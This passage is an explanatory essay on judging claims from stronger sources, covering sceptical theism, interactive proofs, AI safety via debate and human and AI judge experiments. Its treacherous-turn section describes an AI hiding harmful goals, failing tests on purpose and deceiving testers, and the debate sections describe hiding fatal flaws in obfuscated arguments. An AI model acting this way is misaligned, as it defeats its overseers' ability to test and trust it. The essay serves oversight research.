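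Perrine and Wykstra show that the problem could extend to geology. Geologists believe that the Earth is old partly because they would expect to find different rocks if it were young. Suppose the chance of different rocks on a young Earth is 99% if God would not mislead scientists and 10% if he would. If there is a 5% chance that God would mislead them, the overall chance of different rocks is about 95%, and the geologists' evidence easily meets Wykstra's condition. If there is a 60% chance, the overall chance of different rocks falls to about 46%, and the evidence does not meet the condition. A sceptical theist who has no idea what to expect from God cannot easily rule out a 60% chance that he would mislead scientists.

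Perrine and Wykstra offer no solution, but they suspect that philosophers' replies to the more familiar worry about an evil demon who deceives everyone might work here too.

### When a powerful AI passes its tests

In 2015 Danaher compared sceptical theism with an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that the first AI system much more intelligent than people might gain control over the future. Such a system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources that people need to survive.

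Critics suggested testing the system in a closed environment and releasing it only if it consistently behaved well. Bostrom replied that a system with harmful goals might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. He called this change the treacherous turn. The system might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities, or let its makers shut it down because it expected them to build a similar system with similar goals.

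Danaher thinks Bostrom argues in the same way as the sceptical theists. Rowe inferred that some suffering was pointless because it looked pointless, and the testers infer that the system has good aims because its conduct looks good. The sceptical theists and Bostrom reply that a far superior agent may have long-term plans that people cannot see. This matters because, under Wykstra's condition, good conduct shows good aims only if a system with bad aims would probably have behaved differently.

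Danaher argues that if people accept Bostrom's reply, they should be deeply suspicious of every AI system. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz show, was already hiding its intelligence. He thought this could lead to either of two opposite conclusions.

One response is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and that people should abandon or revise it. Engineers constantly rely on how a system has behaved to predict what it will do next, and Danaher wrote in 2015 that this had worked reasonably well. He also compares Bostrom's idea to Hume's argument that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people can understand and still rightly ignore in everyday life. If this response is right, careful testing is better evidence than Bostrom allows, but that would not show that AI is safe.

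The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. People might have to stop all AI research and hope that no existing system was deceiving them. Even a system that seemed to be helping them might do harm in the long run. Danaher adds that sceptical theists can at least look for evidence of God's intentions in a whole universe, if God made it, whereas testers would see an AI system only in an artificial environment. He does not decide between the two conclusions, but asks the people in this debate to settle how likely a possibility must be before they take it seriously.

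The comparison with Hume seems hasty. Restaurant staff may clean the kitchen only when they expect an inspector, whereas the sun behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Someone who distrusts the inspector's report because the kitchen may have been cleaned for the visit can still accept induction.

Passing the tests is still some evidence of good aims. Suppose that 1,000 out of 2,000 systems have good aims and pass every test. Of the 1,000 with bad aims, half can hide them indefinitely, and the other half have a 50% chance of failing each test. After ten tests, nearly all of that second half have failed at least once. About 1,500 systems have passed every test, and 1,000 of them have good aims, so a system that passes has a 67% chance of having good aims, up from 50% before testing. More tests of the same kind can't raise the chance above 67%. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems with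 bad aims could hide them indefinitely, the chance would rise to 99%.

So the choice between Danaher's two conclusions depends largely on how many systems with bad aims could deceive their testers, and on how bad the results would be. The researcher Kaj Sotala objected to Danaher's remark about existing systems on these grounds. According to Danaher's summary of his article for IEET, a technology think tank, Sotala held that people knew enough about how such systems worked to be fairly sure no AI project had reached that point. Danaher conceded that he had pushed the point too far, but he still thought researchers trying to build a superintelligent system could create one capable of a treacherous turn without noticing, because they had no good idea what signs to look for. Sotala's reassurance depended on knowledge of how the systems of the time worked, so it would not extend to a later system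 that people understood less well, however many tests that system had passed.

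## Making a stronger source's claims checkable

A judge who can check a system's claims does not need to know its intentions. If someone tells her that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, she can multiply them to check, whether or not he is honest. So she might accept a superior source's claims only if they come in a form she can check. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail which claims can be checked this way. They call the source the prover and the judge the verifier, and they assume that the verifier has no reason to trust the prover.

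### Hard to find but easy to check

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Suppose the judge wants to know whether it has a factor smaller than itself that ends in 7. If a source says yes and gives her the factor, an ordinary computer can confirm in a fraction of a second that it divides RSA-2048 with no remainder.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a proof that a verifier can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Multiplying two numbers by the school method is quick in this sense, since it takes four times as long when both numbers have twice as many digits. Searching for a factor by trying every candidate is not quick, because the time grows tenfold with every two extra digits. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions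 no computer can answer quickly without help, but nobody has proved it.

The definition guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". In the factoring case, a source can also prove a "no" by listing all the prime factors. But suppose an AI system writes a long plan and the judge asks whether it contains a hidden message. Someone who finds a message can show it to her. If there isn't one, there may be no short way to prove that.

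Outside mathematics, whether an answer is easier to check than to find depends on the task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a hard problem at a glance, and a programmer who has written good tests can run them on any program written to do the job.

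### Whether checking is really easier than producing

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people are wrong to conclude from NP that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, he writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier there. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

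Paul Christiano, who works on the same problems, replied that a judge who gets a program she can't follow can ask for a clearer one. He and others also note that it is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to see that general relativity fits the observations than to come up with the theory. Similarly, an engineer who could never build a quantum computer can test one by running it.

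Another example in the same discussion supports Christiano's view more than it first seems to. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The judge can remove this difficulty by requiring the primes too.

Wentworth answered that checking is hard when someone is trying to fool the judge. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to do it if they would be executed for missing one. Christiano replied that nobody would then dare to write papers either. Wentworth added that writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's is secure.

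Christiano agreed about software, because a defender has to look everywhere for a single weakness that an attacker has hidden. But he thinks that when someone correctly claims to have found a weakness, other people can usually confirm it easily, and that AI systems could do the finding. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily decide whether something is a bug once a second system has pointed to it. One commenter objected that a judge who fixes every bug she hears about still doesn't know whether any are left.

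Wentworth also suspected that people could not recognise some flaws even with help, and would mostly fail to notice that they were missing them. Christiano thought people could find out whether such flaws exist by looking for ones that take an expert an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, someone can prove a flaw exists by carrying out the attack, even if nobody can follow her explanation. Christiano had looked at some entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

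In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that most of the goods in his house had avoidable flaws he had not known to look for, so their makers had no reason to fix them. He expected the same to happen when people hand AI safety research to AI systems. Several readers said that he had misdescribed Christiano's view. One pointed out that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A buyer may not notice that a chair will wear out early, but she would probably make a worse one herself. Wentworth replied that with a dangerous AI system, one essential property that is hard to check, such as whether it is deceiving people, is enough to cause disaster.

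Neither side thinks a judge can check everything, but they disagree about how many of the important flaws somebody will find and demonstrate to her, and how much harm a missed one would do. Suppose a helper finds and demonstrates 95% of serious flaws. A shop that uses him to keep out 19 of every 20 dangerous chairs does well. But if a single system has 20 such flaws, any of which would be disastrous, and his chances of finding and demonstrating each are independent, he has only a 36% chance of doing so for all 20.

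### Catching a liar with random questions

A judge can question the source as well as read its proof. Harsha (2021), in *Computational Complexity*, notes that questioning alone gives her no real extra power. If the source can predict her questions, it can write out all the answers beforehand as another written proof. She gains power when she chooses her questions at random.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if someone could turn one into the other by moving the dots around, without cutting or adding any lines. A ring of six dots is not isomorphic to two separate triangles, although both graphs have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot. With thousands of dots, the judge may be unable to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic.

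If they are, the source can prove it by telling her which dot in one graph matches which dot in the other. If they are not, there may be no short proof to send. According to the lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs*, nobody knows whether this question belongs to NP. But the source can still convince her as follows:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its dots at random and sends the source the result.
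3. The source tells her which graph she started from.
4. She counts the round as passed if the answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough source can always work out which one she shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of the first looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second, so even an infinitely clever source can only guess, and will be right half the time. If she repeats the test with a new coin toss and shuffle each round, a false claim passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for twenty.

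These figures give the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that a claim that has passed is false. Suppose the judge initially sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the graphs differ. Ten correct answers multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises her estimate to about 51%. Twenty correct answers raise it to 99.9%.

The piano owner who could not hear whether a string was slightly flat could test her tuner in the same way. Most notes on a piano have two or three strings that should sound alike. She could toss a coin to choose between two such strings, pluck the chosen one out of his sight, and ask him which it was. If he is right twenty times in a row, she has excellent evidence that the strings sound different, although she can't hear the difference. The test doesn't show which string is flat, so she still has to take his word for that.

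### What IP = PSPACE means

IP, short for "interactive proof", is the class of yes-or-no questions that a judge and a source can settle through this kind of conversation. An honest source can almost always convince the judge when the answer is "yes", and no source has more than a small chance of convincing her of "yes" when the answer is "no". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length), even if it needed billions of years. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same.

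PSPACE seems to be much larger than NP. It includes the problem of deciding who wins a game like chess on a board of any size, as long as the rules limit the number of moves. A perfect player could therefore convince the chess beginner that White wins against every defence, without her having to find Black's best replies.

Shamir's proof built on a way of checking enormous sums. For a small example, take the expression 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four possible values are 0, 0, 2 and 5, which add up to 7. Suppose the source claims the total is 9. The judge asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of y while leaving x open. The correct formula is 7x, which gives 0 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1. The source can't send that, because the judge would see that 0 + 7 is not 9. It has to send a false formula, such as 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 and so adds up to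 9.

The judge now picks a random x from 1 to 1,000, say 512. The source's formula gives 3,585. She works out 2x + 3xy herself and gets 1,024 for y = 0 and 2,560 for y = 1, which add up to 3,584. The totals differ, so the source has lied. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula would give the right total for at most one of the thousand numbers she might have picked.

With 20 letters instead of two, there would be more than a million values to add up. The judge would need only about 20 rounds, and in each one the source would have to defend the formula it had just given. A lying source would have at most about a 2% chance of passing the check, and the judge could reduce this by picking from a larger range of numbers.

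None of this depends on the source's character, but it does depend on the judge:

- She needs a precisely defined question. She can shuffle a graph or put a number into a formula, but nobody knows how to turn "Will this medicine be safe?" into either.
- She must not make mistakes. If she always drops the same line when she copies the first graph, the source can learn to recognise her mistake and pass every round with two isomorphic graphs.
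- Her random choices must be unpredictable. A source that knows how her coin will land can also pass every round.

A computer can help her avoid mistakes, but she then has to trust the computer and its program. The theorem also allows the source unlimited computing power. A real source may be confident of a true answer for good reasons and still be unable to do the calculations its side of the conversation requires.

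### Setting two strong sources against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed replacing the random questions with an opponent. In their zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his colleagues hoped that training systems to win would make them honest, which would follow if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

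In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution herself. She also doesn't have to hear every argument about the two places, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last argument. Similarly, the chess beginner could learn something about who was winning a position by watching two grandmasters play it out and seeing the result.

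The method works best when a debater has to break a large claim into smaller ones. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks how many are below 500. Alice correctly says 95, which commits her to 74 in the upper half. Bob knows there are only 73, so he tells the judge to look in that half. Alice must then divide it in two, and the process repeats. After about ten steps they are arguing about a single number, such as 713, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check that number, and it isn't prime, since 23 × 31 = 713. For the primes below a trillion, they would need about 40 steps.

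Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory. A judge who can only check one system's answers is limited to questions in NP. If she hears two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE. An interactive proof can do the same with a single source, but it requires algebra, while a debate only requires the judge to follow the last step. They called these results analogies and left it to experiments to show whether people can judge such debates well.

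Debate also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. If one debater says that a coin landed heads, the other says tails, and the judge never sees the coin, she can't tell who is right from their arguments, however good they are. Debate can narrow the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters, but a gap in information remains unless one of them can show her the missing fact.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

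Bob could help the judge with the primes because he knew which half contained the false count. In other debates, the honest debater can know that an argument is wrong but not where, as Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found that the dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

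They use the number RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. Computers can quickly show that a number has factors without finding any of them, so both debaters know that this one does. The dishonest debater still claims that it has none. He picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but his opponent can't say which, because nobody knows enough about the factors. If she guesses, he splits the range she chose in the same way.

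A debater who can't find the flaw in her opponent's argument can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and he can say the same about hers. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps. All of hers are true, and one of his is false. If the judge picks 20 steps of his argument at random and checks them perfectly, the judge has a 2% chance of finding the false one and a 98% chance of seeing no flaw in either argument.

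Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge might learn that factoring is hard and discount any argument that depends on it. The physics debates worried them more, because they found no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Honest arguments were often long too, and some would have failed if any one of many steps had been wrong.

An expert often has to give a long argument. She may have reached her conclusion quickly, using concepts and instincts that took her years to acquire, but a layperson needs every step spelled out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about an AI system, whose own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could judge is too long for it to write down. The debaters then have to choose which parts to show the judge, which gives a dishonest one the chance to hide a flaw. Earlier results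 about debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the flaw was.

Kelvin's argument was honest and much shorter than these, yet his critics took decades to find its flaw. A source that wanted to hide a false assumption could make it much harder to find.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these claims and mark its estimate as too high or too low. The two systems repeat this process with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover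 gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and loses points if it was wrong.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, all of which would have to be true. One of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator rates each at 90%, and since it also knows that one must be false, it rejects the main claim. If the prover picks one of the ten at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when that claim turns out to be true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

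(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.

A dishonest prover could beat the estimator only by knowing more about where the flaw was, so obfuscation no longer helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average without using vastly more computing power. An honest prover needs to know whether each of its smaller claims is true and to have what they call a stable argument.

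An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose someone concludes that most studies of a drug found that it works, because two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion, however many studies there are. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave the judge with no confidence in the conclusion.

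The procedure rejects a true claim if every argument for it is unstable. That is the safer mistake when accepting a false claim could be disastrous, but it limits what the judge can learn. The method saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, and the two are equal in a mathematical proof where every step is necessary. The method is better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. The prover can also use only a limited number of parts at once in practice, because the proven bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts used. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

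The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected text is dated July 2026.

### Judging criticisms instead of answers

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the judge an even narrower job in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They wanted to compare AI systems on mathematical questions that people might no longer be able to set or mark. Other AI systems look for mistakes in an answer, and each has to make a specific criticism that someone can check by reading a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to one step or a contradiction between two lines. The judge decides only whether the criticism is correct. An answer stands if no criticism of it succeeds.

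A critic can also complain that an answer leaves out steps the judge would need to check it. This stops a system from winning by being incomprehensible, but it also means a correct answer can lose because its author explained it badly.

They tried this with eight AI systems. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and answered the questions the others had written, which produced 2,464 answers. AI judges settled the criticisms they agreed about, and people with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling the rest. The resulting ranking of the systems was close to the one from ordinary mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when a weak system replaced the human judges, even when that system was GPT-3.5, which came last at answering the questions. This supports the idea that a judge can assess criticisms of work she could not do herself. But the critics were not trying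 to train or trick a particular judge, and the human judges could use AI to help them understand the problems.

When the judge correctly upholds a criticism, she learns that the answer is wrong. An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, and how much confidence she should have in it depends on what share of the wrong answers the critics expose. Suppose that half of 200 answers are right, that she never upholds a bad criticism, and that the critics expose 80 of the 100 wrong answers. Then 120 answers survive, and 83% of them are right. If the authors hide their mistakes so well that the critics expose only 20, then 180 answers survive, and 56% of them are right.

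The experiment gives some idea of how often wrong answers went undetected. Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had proved wrong, paired those that addressed the same question, and had another AI system look for contradictions within each pair. It found that the two answers could not both be right in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The number of undetected mistakes may be higher, since two answers can agree and both be wrong. The strongest systems contradicted each other in at most 0.4% of pairs, which could mean they made few mistakes or tended to make the same ones.

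Mathematics suits this method because a wrong proof must contain at least one faulty step. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where mistakes don't leave such clear evidence, and they leave open whether it could work for ethics or policy.

### When nobody can say what a correct answer would be

All of these methods assume that the judge could recognise the right answer to a small enough question. Sometimes she can't, and more computing power would not help. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of a man who wants to know which fridge best fits his long-term values. He can check each fridge's price and size, but he can't write down a test that the best one would pass, because neither what he says he wants nor what he usually buys exactly matches those values.

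Suppose a superior source gave a buyer a proof that one fridge was best. A computer might confirm that every step followed from the premises. But some premises would be about the buyer's values, and he would be no better at checking them than at choosing the fridge.

A debate could still help him realise what he cares about, for example if one side points out that a fridge is too noisy for a small flat. But he might also accept a description of his values because a skilled debater made it sound attractive, and he would have no answer key to check it against. The patient deciding whether three more months of life are worth a painful operation is in the same position. Two doctors arguing could expose a false survival figure, but if they agree on all the figures and still disagree about what she should do, neither can point to a step for her to check.

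## Experiments with people judging stronger debaters

Researchers have run experiments to see whether debate works as well in practice as Irving and colleagues hoped. They need questions whose answers they know, so that they can mark the judge right or wrong, and debaters who are better placed than the judge to answer them. Some researchers create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge and letting the debaters read it. Others aim for a capacity gap by giving everyone the same material but choosing a judge who is worse at the task.

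Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong party, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. The researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and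 people did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and the questions were about science-fiction stories. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show her short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. She could also ask questions and choose when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

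In debates, 46% of judges' mistakes came when the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage. In consultancies, 52% happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill at arguing should therefore help the judge in a debate but hurt her in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two procedures when OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at either debating or deceiving.

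*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a later version of GPT-4 and did find a difference. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and two possible answers. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince. AI judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when consultants were.

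The genuine quotations probably explain much of this success, because they gave the judge evidence that neither side could fake. If one debater claims that the captain abandoned his crew, the other can quote the line in which he goes back for them. The judge could have found that line herself if she had been allowed to read the story. These experiments therefore show that debaters can pick out the right facts for a judge who would understand them, but they are much weaker evidence that debate would help a judge who has read the whole story and still can't work out the answer.

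### Weaker judges who see the same material

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both gaps in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI systems instead of people as judges. Three of their nine sets of questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

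Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer alone, and on tasks without a hidden article, the judges did little or no better with debate than alone. If a judge were right 70% of the time alone, 55% after a consultancy and 70% after a debate, debate would beat consultancy by 15 percentage points without having helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

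They also let the consultant choose its own answer. The judges believed it equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued against a debater's chosen answer, the judges were much better at noticing when the choice was wrong, though slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One AI system proposed an answer and defended it. Another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker system judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. No system had to argue for a position it had not chosen. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

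A judge that approved every answer could look good if most answers were right, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the judge's score is

2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves them all. It is right 80% of the time, but it scores 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

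Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of systems. In three, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.16 over consultancy, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In one of these three pairs, the judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger system solved 62.5%. Debate can therefore help despite a gap in ability, at least when the judge is an AI system.

With the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The judge in one of the unsuccessful pairs had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic. With a critic, that share fell to between 16%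 and 31%, because the judge tended to summarize what the speakers had said instead of working through the problem.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, their results also can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. A single criticism helped judges as much as a whole debate, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. This gives some support to the narrower task Marro and colleagues gave their judges, deciding whether one specific criticism was correct.

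### Non-experts judging debates between AI systems

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to human judges, collecting 507 decisions from non-experts recruited online who agreed not to look anything up. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes.

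Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed before they read any arguments. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, people first said whether humans had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country had supported exploratory research and then given up because supersonic flight was not viable. After reading three rounds of debate, in which each debater could write up to 100 words a round, they chose again.

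Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where people could question a single copy of Claude, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Converting the published percentages into numbers of people shows who changed their minds:

| Procedure and earlier view of the topic | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
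|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct view | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, mistaken view | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy, correct view | 48 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, mistaken view | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

The consultant changed more people's minds than the debate did, but often to the wrong answer. Of the 80 people who spoke to the consultant, 34 switched answers, slightly more than half of them to the wrong one. Only 23 of the 92 people who read a debate switched, but 19 of them moved to the right answer. Average confidence also rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after a debate, from 58 to 68, although only the debate made people more accurate.

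Carro and colleagues report a p-value of .028 for the debate result, after allowing for the number of comparisons they made. Of the people who switched answers, 19 moved to the right one and 4 to the wrong one, and a split at least that uneven would be rare if debates were equally likely to move people in either direction. But 54 of the 92 people were wrong to begin with, so more people could move towards the truth than away from it. If 23 people chosen at random had switched, about 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one. The actual split was better than that, but the larger number of people who started out wrong explains part of the improvement.

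The debate group also happened to start from a lower score than the others. After the debate, it was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it. One group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and the other's from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction. The average improvement across all three groups was about 10 percentage points, which is probably a better estimate than 16.

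Even after the debate, 39 of the 92 judges (42%) chose the wrong answer. Those who began with a mistaken view of the topic improved the most, from 20% correct to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers from people who were at least 75% confident, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all answers in that sample.

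Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the topic as a whole. After the debate, they asked another 89 people a different question from the one the debaters had argued about. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. These people were right 50.6% of the time on the earlier question and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carried over to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction) and may well have been chance.

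### Whether several judges do better than one

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read a debate on the same subject into 72 groups of three and counted the majority's answer as the group's. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result for human judges in the study (p = .028).

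Voting can make a group more accurate than its members without anyone learning more. If three people are each right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 63% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when members are more likely to be wrong than right, so if each is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time. In the experiment, groups in which most members started with a mistaken view of the topic were right only 44% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes.

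In one condition, people discussed the question in small groups for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, which did not improve their accuracy (it went from 63.0% to 62.2%). Group votes were more accurate than group discussions, but Carro and colleagues assembled the voting groups afterwards from existing answers, so the result needs to be tested with groups formed in advance.

### AI judges in the same debates

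Weaker AI systems gained little from the debates in most settings, and some became less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller system, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think many of these judges had little to gain because they already knew most of the answers from their training. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them, but they did not vary the gap in a controlled way.

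In other tests, the researchers put AI judges on panels and instructed each to start from a correct or a mistaken view. When the judges were all copies of the same system, they often adopted the majority's view. On panels of three, a lone judge with the correct view abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the mistaken view abandoned it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels of different systems, though for panels of three this difference could have been chance. Companies that want to use AI judges because people are too slow or expensive can't assume that debate will help those judges as it helped people.

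### How large the gap was

Carro and colleagues meant to test a gap in ability, but many of their human judges mainly lacked information. None of the questions required a long chain of reasoning, and a judge who didn't know whether supersonic airliners ever existed could have found out in a minute if she had been allowed to search. She was also worse off in one respect than the judges who couldn't read the story, because nobody guaranteed that anything the debaters told her was genuine. In the supersonic debate, one side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembered Concorde could use that to decide the question, but one who had never heard of it had to choose between two assertions.

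Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not ask experts to check them, which may have made some questions harder than they intended. For example, the United States funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this could reasonably find the supposedly false statement about American research at least half right.

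### Persuasion without regard to truth

A judge who relies on argument needs true claims to be easier to argue for than false ones. If a source is just as convincing when it is wrong, being convinced by it gives her no evidence that it is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how convincing AI systems can be, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had researched the proposals in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems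 raised it by 4.6 points more.

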